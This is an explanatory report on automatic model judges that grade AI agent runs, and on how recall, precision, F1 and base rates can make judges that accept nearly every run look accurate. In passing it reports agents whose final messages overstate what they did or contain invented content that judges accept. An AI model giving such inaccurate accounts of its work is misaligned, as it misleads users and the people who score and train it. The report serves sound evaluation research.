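# Automatic judges of AI agent runs that label nearly everything a success

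## What does an automatic judge of agent runs do, and how is it checked?

An AI agent is a language model that can operate tools such as a web browser, a phone or a desktop computer. A user gives it a task in ordinary words. The agent picks an action, looks at the result and picks the next one, until it stops. An automatic judge is a model that reads the record of such an attempt, called a run, and labels it a success or a failure. Researchers use these labels to score agents and to train them, so it matters how often a judge is wrong and in which direction. A judge that labels nearly every run a success misses hardly any real successes, but nobody can use its labels to tell which runs failed.

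### The record of a run

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of web agent runs labeled by experts, includes a run that an automatic judge wrongly accepted. In this task from VisualWebArena, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that uses self-hosted websites, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box from a shop's Cereals category. It found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, told the user it had found the cheapest one, and stopped without placing the order. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the record, wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, and labeled the run a success.

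Researchers call such a record a trajectory or transcript. Lù and colleagues write it as a sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action such as a click or some typed text, and each r is the agent's stated reason for that action. An observation holds a screenshot and two text versions of the page: the full tree of its elements, and a leaner "accessibility tree" derived from it. The run ends with a last observation and, usually, a message to the user.

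Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the cereal run, the database held no order. Most judges never check the environment and instead infer the outcome from the transcript, much of which the agent wrote.

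### Why a model does the judging

The older method is to write a script for each task. WebArena, a widely used web benchmark, has 812 tasks, each with a handwritten test that, for example, compares an element of a page with a stored reference. Scripts are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, and they remain the natural choice for programming tasks, where tests either pass or fail. But they are hard to extend. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that handwritten checks cover only a handful of curated tasks and do not work on stored runs that have no live environment to inspect. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *SeekJudge* that every application needs its own parser, which breaks when the application changes version, and that stored answers become outdated, for instance when a company appoints a new chief executive.

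Scripts also reject good answers that their writers did not foresee. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the script failed it for not giving only the name. Lù and colleagues found that, across their collection, the benchmarks' own scripts accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts called successful. Anthropic reports similar trouble with CORE-Bench, where the grader penalised 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, one model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

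People handle such variants easily but slowly. Labelling 1,019 runs took Sun and colleagues roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes a run. That is feasible for a test set, but not for the millions of verdicts that they say evaluation and training now require.

Developers use the judge's verdicts in three ways. They score an agent by running it on a few hundred tasks and reporting the share of accepted runs as its success rate. They also choose training examples by sampling many runs, keeping those the judge accepts and training a model to imitate them, which is called rejection fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning. Finally, they use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. Wan and colleagues trained agents this way, with their judge replacing the benchmark's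 scripts. Success on held-out tasks, as measured by those scripts, was on average 3.3 percentage points higher than with script rewards, so a model judge can provide the reward for training.

### What a judge reads and returns

Two papers from early 2024 set the pattern for these judges. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, built an agent for live websites and needed a way to grade its open-ended answers. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, and asked for an explanation followed by SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. Their prompt told the model to trust the screenshots where they contradicted the answer, but to trust the answer on anything the screenshots did not show. A few months later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, gave their judges the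 instruction, the list of actions, the final screen and the agent's reply. One version of the judge received the screen as an image, and another received a text description of it written by a separate model. Both versions wrote out their reasoning and then a one-word status.

Both groups checked their judges mainly by overall agreement. On 300 tasks, He and colleagues found that GPT-4V matched the human verdict 75.3% of the time when it saw one screenshot and 85.3% when it saw them all. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.51 to 0.70, about the same as among the human annotators. Pan and colleagues' best judge on WebArena agreed with the benchmark's scripts 82.1% of the time, and their best on Android tasks agreed with human verdicts 92.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues put the breakdown by type of error in an appendix.

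Agreement alone doesn't show whether a judge errs more often toward success or failure, as results in the WebVoyager paper suggest. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4V did (kappa 0.72 against 0.70). But when both judged the GPT-4V agent on the full task set, GPT-4o gave it a success rate of 63.0% and GPT-4V gave it 57.1%, so the paper described GPT-4o as more lenient. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still follows the WebVoyager protocol with the last 15 screenshots, but uses GPT-4o as the judge because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4V. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) had already reported that this evaluator accepted failures at a high rate, largely because agents' final answers contained invented content. An instruction to believe claims that the screenshots do not show would let such content pass.

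Newer judges differ mostly in how they choose their evidence. WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?*, reads the full list of actions and only the few screenshots most relevant to the task, and it leaves out the agent's final answer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which first writes criteria from the task alone and then looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. Some judges receive only text. In the comparison in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), each judge received the goal; the address, action and shortened reasoning for every step; and up to 12,000 characters of text from the final page.

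Judges also differ in their output. Many return yes or no. Those in *To Jev or Not to Jev* return a probability of success, which becomes a verdict at a cut-off of 0.5. Wan and colleagues compute a continuous score and apply their own threshold. Changing the threshold makes a judge more or less lenient, even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Gold labels

According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers often pick a benchmark, use the judge that comes with it and report the numbers without questioning them. Testing the judge itself (meta-evaluation) requires a set of runs with verdicts that the tester treats as true. These verdicts, called gold labels, normally come from people.

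Sun and colleagues labeled their set more carefully than most. Three annotators independently read each run in full, including every screenshot, thought and action. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the run together and decided. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the environment. In the finished set, 43% of the runs are successes.

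Such rules matter because "success" is ambiguous. If an agent does everything right but then reaches a login page it has no password for, Rosset and colleagues give it full marks for process but a failure for outcome, since the user still doesn't have what they asked for. Here, a judge's verdict means its verdict on the outcome.

People disagree even about outcomes. Two annotators working separately on the runs of Rosset and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.57. When the annotators then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 from success to failure. They may have sometimes deferred to the verifier's confident reasoning, but one annotator described having given credit to workflows that looked right and never delivered the answer. The same team had an expert re-read 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successes, and the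 expert disputed 8. Gold labels therefore contain errors, at least some of them lenient, and a judge that makes the same errors will appear more accurate than it is.

### The two-by-two table

Once every run has both a verdict and a gold label, there are four possible combinations. Take an invented set of 100 runs:

| | Gold label: success | Gold label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 true positives (TP) | 18 false positives (FP) | 54 |
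| Judge rejects | 4 false negatives (FN) | 42 true negatives (TN) | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This report treats success as the positive class, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepted, like the cereal run, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejected. By contrast, when Wan and colleagues score verdicts on single steps, they count an erroneous step as the positive, so high recall means catching many errors.

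All the basic measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | In words | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all runs that truly succeeded | (TP + FN) / all runs | 40/100 = 40% |
| Recall | share of true successes that the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 36/40 = 90% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) | 36/54 ≈ 67% |
| Specificity | share of true failures that the judge rejects | TN / (TN + FP) | 42/60 = 70% |
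| Accuracy | share of all runs on which judge and gold label agree | (TP + TN) / all runs | 78/100 = 78% |

Recall is also called the true positive rate, and specificity the true negative rate. Many papers instead report the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, or 18/60 (30%) in this example. This invented judge tends to be lenient. It would report a success rate of 54% when the true rate is 40%, and a third of the runs it passed on as training examples would be failures.

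Recall looks only at the runs that succeeded, and specificity only at those that failed. Accuracy mixes the two, in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In the example, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. The formula also helps interpret the 2024 validation figures. The WebArena agent whose runs Pan and colleagues judged succeeded on only about 15% of its tasks. At that base rate, specificity gets 85% of the weight in the formula, and a judge that rejected every run unread would have agreed with the scripts about 85% of the time, more often than the best of the real judges at 82.1%. The real judges were still of some use, though the accuracy figure could not have shown it, because an agent that retried whenever the judge reported a failure improved its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms. The 85.3% that He and colleagues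 reported is much better evidence, since their agent succeeded on 59.1% of its tasks by human count, and at that base rate rejecting every run would score only about 41%.

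## Why does accepting every run give perfect recall?

A judge loses recall only when it rejects a run that succeeded. A judge that accepts every run never makes that mistake, so its recall is 100% on any set of runs. The information retrieval textbook hosted by Stanford NLP makes the same point about search systems, which can always reach a recall of 1 by returning every document for every query.

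### The scores of an all-accept judge

In a set of N runs with base rate p, pN runs succeeded and (1 − p)N failed. An all-accept judge puts every run in the top row of the two-by-two table, giving pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives, and no true or false negatives.

| Measure | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | pN / (pN + 0) | 1 |
| Specificity | 0 / (0 + (1 − p)N) | 0 |
| Precision | pN / N | p |
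| Accuracy | (pN + 0) / N | p |

A judge that accepts every run has 100% recall and 0% specificity on any set that contains both successes and failures. Its precision and accuracy both equal the base rate, the share of runs that succeeded, which depends on the agent and the tasks and not on the judge.

Many papers also report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. It is their harmonic mean:

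F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The invented judge from the previous section, with 36 true positives, 18 false positives and 4 false negatives, has an F1 of 72/94, or 77%. A judge that accepts every run has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of runs that succeeded, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

F1 uses the harmonic mean partly so that a system can't score well by returning everything. The Stanford NLP textbook points out that a system that returns every document has 100% recall, so the ordinary average of its precision and recall is always at least 50%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning everything gives an F1 of only 0.02%.

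That protection depends on successes being rare, and in sets of agent runs they often aren't. *To Jev or Not to Jev* compared judges on AgentRewardBench runs, 32% of which were successes, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 48%. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 492 of 931 runs (52.8%) were successes, which would give the same judge an F1 of 69%.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives an example from software that labels words by part of speech. The word "water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time. Some systems labeled it a noun every time, which gave them 100% recall, 90% precision, 90% accuracy and an F1 of 95% for nouns. Giving precision more weight than recall doesn't help, because any weighted average of 90% and 100% lies between the two. Powers noticed the problem because developers were raising F1 by replacing proper statistical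 methods with this kind of guess.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Powers accepts that this is reasonable when only one class matters, as in web search, where nobody cares how many irrelevant pages the engine left out. With agent judges, however, a correct rejection is useful because it keeps a bad example out of a training set or prompts an agent to try again. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. When 80% of runs succeed, a judge that accepts every run has an F1 of 89% if success is the positive class, but 0 if failure is, because it has found no failures.

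### Judges that guess

Now suppose the judge accepts each run with probability q, without looking at it. On average it accepts a share q of the successes and the same share q of the failures. Its expected counts are

TP = pqN, FP = (1 − p)qN, FN = p(1 − q)N, TN = (1 − p)(1 − q)N

Suppose a fraction p of N runs succeeded, and a judge guesses by accepting each run with probability q. On average, it accepts pqN of the pN successful runs, so its recall is q. Its precision is pqN / (pqN + (1 − p)qN), which simplifies to p because q cancels. A guessing judge can therefore raise its recall from 10% to 100% by accepting more runs, without lowering its precision.

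If a judge accepts runs at random with probability q, its expected recall is q and its precision is the base rate p. Its F1 is therefore 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q to its maximum at q = 1, where the judge accepts every run. At a base rate of 20%, a judge that accepts half the runs at random has an F1 of 29%, and one that accepts them all has 33%. At a base rate of 80%, the figures are 62% and 89%. *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) derives the same result for every weighting of precision against recall, and concludes that the always-positive classifier is the baseline any useful classifier has to beat.

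If a judge guesses, accepting each run with probability q, its accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Accuracy therefore rises with q if more than half the runs succeeded and falls if fewer did. On a hard benchmark, where most runs fail, the judge gets its best accuracy by rejecting everything, as in the earlier WebArena example. But it gets its best F1 by accepting everything, whatever the success rate, as long as some runs succeeded.

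Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for classifiers that assign every example the same score. They also worked out which cut-off is best when developers tune a classifier for F1. If a judge's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 30% of the runs it rates at 30% really succeeded, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the judge can reach. This cut-off is never above 0.5, and it is lower for weaker judges. A judge whose best F1 is 67% should accept any run it rates as having at least a one-in-three chance of success. A judge with no information gives every run the same probability p, the overall success rate. Its best cut-off is p/(1 + p), which is lower than p, so it accepts every run.

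Lipton and colleagues saw this when they built a program to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 tags and tuned it for F1 averaged over the tags. When the program had no useful information about a rare tag, tuning pushed the cut-off for applying that tag close to zero. The program then applied several rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. A developer who tunes an agent judge for F1 could make it more lenient in the same way, and the effect would be largest for judges that are poor at telling success from failure.

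### How precision depends on the base rate

Most judges do better than guess. Let r be a judge's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N runs it correctly accepts prN and wrongly accepts (1 − p)fN, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and uses it to predict how precision changes with the mix of positives and negatives. With r and f held fixed, precision approaches 1 as the share of successful runs approaches 1. It approaches 0 as that share approaches 0, unless the judge never accepts a failed run.

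The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × r / f

Precision depends on the judge only through the ratio r/f. If the judge accepts every run or guesses at random, r equals f, so the ratio is 1 and precision stays at the base rate. If r is larger than f, accepted runs are more likely to be successes than runs picked at random.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as precision minus the base rate. They studied reasoning problems where one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct equals the checker's precision, so the gain is the improvement from checking. In experiments with 144 pairs of models and at most ten attempts per problem, the predicted gain tracked the real one well. A checker that accepts everything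 has zero gain because it always takes the first answer.

Because precision depends so strongly on the base rate, a judge's published precision is a poor guide to how it would do on other runs. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the judge Kev-4B had a recall of 88.0% and a precision of 65.3% on the set with 32% successes. Solving the formula for f gives a false positive rate of about 22%. If the judge kept both rates on a set where 80% of runs succeeded, its precision would be about 94%, though it would be no better at spotting failures.

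### An example with 1,000 runs

This example compares an all-accept judge with an informative one that has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Each judges 1,000 runs from a weak agent, 200 of which succeeded, and 1,000 from a strong agent, 800 of which succeeded.

| | All-accept, 20% succeed | Informative, 20% succeed | All-accept, 80% succeed | Informative, 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
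| True positives | 200 | 140 | 800 | 560 |
| False positives | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| False negatives | 0 | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| True negatives | 0 | 720 | 0 | 180 |
| Recall | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Precision | 20% | 64% | 80% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| F1 | 33% | 67% | 89% | 81% |

On the weak agent's runs, the all-accept judge scores far below the informative judge on every metric except recall. On the strong agent's runs, it scores higher on accuracy and F1 as well as recall, even though it identifies none of the 200 failures and the informative judge catches 180. The informative judge leads only on precision, and the all-accept judge's 80% precision would hardly look alarming on its own.

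The accuracy figures are correct as a count of errors. The informative judge makes 260 mistakes on the strong agent's runs and the all-accept judge makes 200. Accepting everything would be the better policy here if wrongly rejecting a run did as much harm as wrongly accepting one, but a developer who believed that would have no reason to pay for a judge.

For these two judges, the order switches at a base rate of 75% for accuracy and 67% for F1. More generally, a judge beats the all-accept judge on F1 only if

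r > p + (1 − p)f

On a graph of recall against false positive rate, this boundary is a straight line that ends at the all-accept judge in the top right corner. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) plots such lines of equal F1 for base rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and their slopes change with the base rate. When most runs succeed, it is hard to beat the all-accept judge's F1, because even a judge that never accepts a failure needs a recall above p. With 80% successes, a judge that catches every failure and accepts 75% of the successes has an F1 of 86%, three points below the all-accept judge.

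### Strong agents and easy tasks

A judge that accepts every run therefore has low precision and accuracy only when failures are common. Some agents already succeed often enough for such a judge to score well. The agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of its runs, so an all-accept judge would have an F1 of 81%. The judge would make no mistakes on the 77 tasks where the agent succeeded all eight times. One model reached 95% on the repaired CORE-Bench, where accepting every run would give an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 97%.

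In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o was given each final write-up without the reasoning that preceded it. The solutions came from two models, one that was right 35.0% of the time and another that was right 75.4% of the time.

| GPT-4o as judge | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
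| Base rate | 35.0% | 75.4% |
| Recall | 60.8% | 85.1% |
| Specificity | 58.3% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy | 59.2% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 14 points with the stronger solver, while the share of wrong solutions it caught fell by 24 points. Liang and colleagues explain that the stronger solver leaves fewer wrong answers for the judge to misclassify, but this accounts for only part of the gain. If GPT-4o had kept the recall and specificity it had with the weaker solver, the higher base rate would have lifted its accuracy only to about 60%. GPT-4o also became more lenient, accepting about 80% of the stronger solver's answers compared with 48% of the weaker one's. Because three-quarters of the stronger solver's answers were correct, this leniency raised accuracy even though GPT-4o barely improved at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often it accepted each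 was 19 points for the weaker solver and 20 for the stronger. Accepting every answer from the stronger solver unread would have been slightly more accurate, at 75.4%.

These results also limit what the precision formula can predict, because it treats r and f as fixed, and GPT-4o's false positive rate went from 42% to 66% when the solver changed. A stronger agent may make different mistakes from a weak one, and those mistakes may be harder to see. Estimates that apply a judge's error rates for one agent to another, like the one for Kev-4B above, are best read as illustrations.

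### Judges that flag everything

Some judges look for faults instead of successes. A fault is then the positive class, and the same algebra applies. A judge that flags every run finds all the faults, and its precision equals the share of runs that are faulty. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on customer-support runs, 75% of which had a planted fault. One small model flagged almost all the runs and had an F1 of 0.852, about what a judge would get by flagging every run.

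A larger model in the same test saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, giving it a precision of about 85% on the test set. Mohammadi calculates that if only 5% of runs had faults, as might happen in ordinary use, precision would drop to 9%, meaning about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false.

The same pattern appears when language models check company accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models 105 sets of accounts, 62 of them with a planted error, and a checklist of relationships to verify. Nine of the fourteen complete test runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean accounts. Another run flagged none of them, so nothing in the accounts made the false alarms unavoidable.

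Recent models can also lean this way. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, judges built on GPT-6 had to point to the mistake in a run or answer that there was none. They answered "no mistake" for only 1 of 47 failed runs, but they reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful ones. At those rates, 85% of the runs they flagged had failed, compared with 82% if they had flagged all 57. Two human annotators read the ten successful runs and 30 of the failed ones. One reported no mistakes in the successful runs and missed 11 of the failures, while the other reported a mistake in one successful run and missed 7 failures. Ten successful runs are too few to measure a false alarm rate precisely, but the gap between the GPT-6 judges and the people is large.

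## How close do real judges come to accepting everything?

In two large tests against human labels, one from 2025 and one from July 2026, no automatic judge accepted every run. Many accepted nearly all the successes and a sizeable share of the failures. On a set of hard runs in the 2026 test, two judges accepted more than 97% of the failures, and their verdicts were no more useful than accepting every run without reading it.

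### The first large test, on web tasks

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,302 agent runs on 351 tasks. The tasks come from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (which uses live websites), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (which use business software). The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 cannot process images, so it was not tested on VisualWebArena. Six researchers who work on web agents labeled the runs. When a second annotator labeled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs again, the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development and tested judges on the other 1,106.

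The comparison covered 12 judges. Two were versions of the judge that Pan and colleagues designed in 2024. A third, NNetNav, reads a summary of how the page changed during the run and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success. The other nine shared a simpler prompt. Each used one of five models and saw the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree.

The published results give precision and recall but not false positive rates, which can be estimated using the share of each agent's runs that experts judged successful. Three agents, with 300 test runs each, succeeded on 33.0%, 31.3% and 22.3% of them, and the Llama agent succeeded on 17.0% of its 206. That makes about 295 successes and 811 failures, an overall success rate of 26.7%. A judge that accepted every run would therefore have a precision of 26.7% and an F1 of 42%.

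The judge built on GPT-4o with the accessibility tree accepted 83.1% of the 295 successful runs, or 245. These made up 69.8% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 351 runs in all, including 106 of the 811 failures (13%). The same calculation for other judges gives the last two columns below.

| Judge on AgentRewardBench | Recall | Precision | Failures accepted | All runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
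| All-accept | 100% | 26.7% | 100% | 100% |
| NNetNav | 82.4% | 52.5% | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini (accessibility tree) | 86.1% | 61.5% | 20% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (accessibility tree) | 89.8% | 64.3% | 18% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (accessibility tree) | 83.1% | 69.8% | 13% | 32% |
| Benchmarks' own scripts | 55.9% | 83.8% | 4% | 18% |

None of these judges comes close to accepting everything. Even NNetNav, the least precise of the 12, had about twice the precision of a judge that accepts every run. Lù and colleagues stress that no judge got above 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs any judge accepted were failures. That error rate is a serious fault in a judge that picks training examples, but much of it comes from how few runs succeeded, since the GPT-4o judge rejected 87% of the failures.

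A judge can have lower precision on one benchmark than on another even though it accepts a smaller share of the failures, because precision also depends on how many of the runs succeeded. On WebArena, where 38% of the runs succeeded, the GPT-4o judge had a precision of 70.2% and accepted about 24% of the failures. On WorkArena++, where 15% succeeded, its precision was 63.0%, but it accepted only 6% of the failures. The most lenient result on any of the five benchmarks was NNetNav's on WebArena, where it accepted 91% of the successes and 48% of the failures.

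The simpler judges also assessed side effects, meaning whether the agent took needless actions that could do unintended harm. Experts found side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge caught 92% of these with a precision of 7.7%, so it must have flagged about 860 runs, more than three-quarters of the set. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 6.5%. The judge assessed success and side effects in a single response, and it was fairly good at judging success but close to useless at judging side effects. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the judge Kev-4B made the opposite error. Its estimated probability of side effects never rose above 0.425 on a sample of 292 of these runs, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it flagged none.

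### Lenient and strict judges

OSReward, a test by Sun and colleagues, is newer and covers more kinds of software. Its 1,019 runs come from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and some last 100 steps. The researchers did not reuse runs from other benchmarks, because flaws in those runs or their labels could be mistaken for errors by the judge. Annotators wrote about 1,500 candidate tasks and kept roughly 800 after checking each other's work. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. People labeled 440 of the resulting runs as successes and 579 as failures.

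Sun and colleagues gave 27 models the same prompt and evidence: the task, the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. They also reported separate results for OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 30% of the runs in this subset are successes.

For each judge they plotted recall, which they call success recall, against specificity, which they call fail recall. A perfect judge has 100% on both. A judge that accepts every run is in the corner with 100% success recall and 0% fail recall, and a judge that rejects every run is in the opposite corner. Judges that guess lie on the straight line between those corners, because their two recalls add up to 100%. A judge's distance from this line measures how well it tells success from failure, and its position between the two corners shows whether it errs toward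 accepting or rejecting runs.

Most of the 27 judges lean toward accepting runs. On the full set, 23 had a higher success recall than fail recall, though a few only slightly. On average, the judges accepted 93% of successes and rejected 77% of failures. On the hard subset, these averages fell to 78% and 41%, so the judges accepted more than half the failures on average. Nine judges rejected fewer than a quarter of those failures. This table shows judges from different parts of the plot.

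| Judge | Success recall, full set | Fail recall, full set | Success recall, hard subset | Fail recall, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
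| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8% | 59.9% | 100.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The three Qwen3-VL models have about 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and the smallest rejected the most failures on both sets, so model size does not explain the order of the lowest-ranked judges.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the most accurate of the judges that stay balanced on both sets. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are strict, especially GPT-5.2, which rejected 70% of the successful runs in the hard subset. Sun and colleagues write that accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge and made up at least 48% of each one's mistakes. By their own figures, this can't be true of GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 successes on the full set and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. Wrong acceptances of any kind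 were therefore just over a quarter of its errors. Most of these judges are lenient, but a developer can't assume that a particular one is.

Many of the cheaper models are lenient. A single pass over the full set cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate on the full set by under three percentage points, but on the hard subset it accepted 56% of the failures, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5.

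### One judge on easy and hard failures

Qwen3-VL-30B comes closest to accepting everything, but only on part of the test. OSReward-Hard is a subset of the full set, so subtracting its counts from the full set's counts gives the judge's results on the remaining 735 runs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Qwen3-VL-30B | Full set | Hard subset | Other 735 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
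| Successes accepted | 439 | 85 | 354 |
| Successes rejected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failures accepted | 311 | 195 | 116 |
| Failures rejected | 268 | 3 | 265 |
| Base rate | 43.2% | 30.3% | 48.2% |
| Precision | 58.5% | 30.4% | 75.3% |
| Fail recall | 46.3% | 1.5% | 69.6% |

On the full set, the judge was lenient but still useful. It accepted 750 runs, of which 439 were successes, so its precision was 58.5%. Accepting every run would have given 43.2%. Of the 269 runs it rejected, only one had succeeded.

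On the hard subset, the judge accepted 280 of the 284 runs, and 85 of the accepted runs were successes. Its precision was 30.4%, against a base rate of 30.3%. It accepted 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures, so its verdicts carried practically no information about whether a run had succeeded. Its F1 was 46.4%, just below the 46.5% that an all-accept judge would get. Its success recall barely differed between the two sets, so a reader who saw only that figure would not notice the problem.

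The other 735 runs show why the full-set figure is hard to interpret alone. There the judge accepted every success and rejected about 70% of the failures. Its overall fail recall is an average of its rates on the two groups, weighted by how many failures each contains:

fail recall = (381/579) × 69.6% + (198/579) × 1.5% ≈ 46.3%

The 46.3% figure does not describe how the judge behaves on either group. With the same judge, it would be lower on a test set with more hard failures and nearly 70% on one with none.

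Other judges also rejected a larger share of ordinary failures than of hard ones. By the same subtraction, GPT-4o rejected about 96% of the failures outside the hard subset, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about 99%. Despite this small difference, GPT-4o rejected only 17% of the hard failures, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 70%.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found an even sharper split in a simulated robot task, where they could control what made a failure hard to see. A robot arm had to place a cube in a tray. In one common failure, which they call a hover, the arm held the cube over the floor of the tray without letting go. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was given a single image of the final position from a low camera in front. The gap beneath the cube was visible if the cube hung above the rim of the tray, but the rim could hide the gap if the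 cube hung lower. Across 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of the 160 high hovers and 148 of the 160 low ones.

They then trained the robot, using the simulator rather than the judge to pick out the successful attempts. Its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, but the judge accepted 50% of the remaining hovers, up from 31%. This was because low hovers grew from 31% to 53% of all hovers. The judge was unchanged, accepting 86% of low hovers before training and 90% after, and 6% and 5% of high ones. The robot's improvement does not explain the whole rise in acceptance. When the researchers retrained the robot on all its attempts, good and bad, its success rate stayed the same, but the judge's acceptance of hovers still rose to 41%.

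A shift of this kind may also explain why GPT-4o became more lenient with the stronger solver in the mathematics example above. The total share of attempts that are wrongly accepted can still fall. In the robot experiment, wrongly accepted hovers fell from 5.0% of all attempts to 0.9% because the trained robot rarely hovered.

People had found most of the runs in OSReward-Hard hard to judge, so Qwen3-VL-30B's fail recall of 1.5% there is a poor estimate of its fail recall on an ordinary batch. Because the runs are hard to judge, some gold labels may also be wrong. However, senior reviewers rechecked every run and corrected 18 labels, and a few remaining errors could not explain the 195 failed runs that the model labeled successes.

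### Equal skill, opposite errors

A lenient judge can tell success from failure as well as a strict one. On the full set in the OSReward table, GPT-4o accepted 97% of successes and 31% of failures, a gap of 66 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, accepting 73% and 8%, but its gap was almost the same at 65 points. On the hard subset, GPT-4o accepted most runs and GPT-5.2 rejected most, but the gap shrank to about 8 points for both, so neither distinguished successes from failures well.

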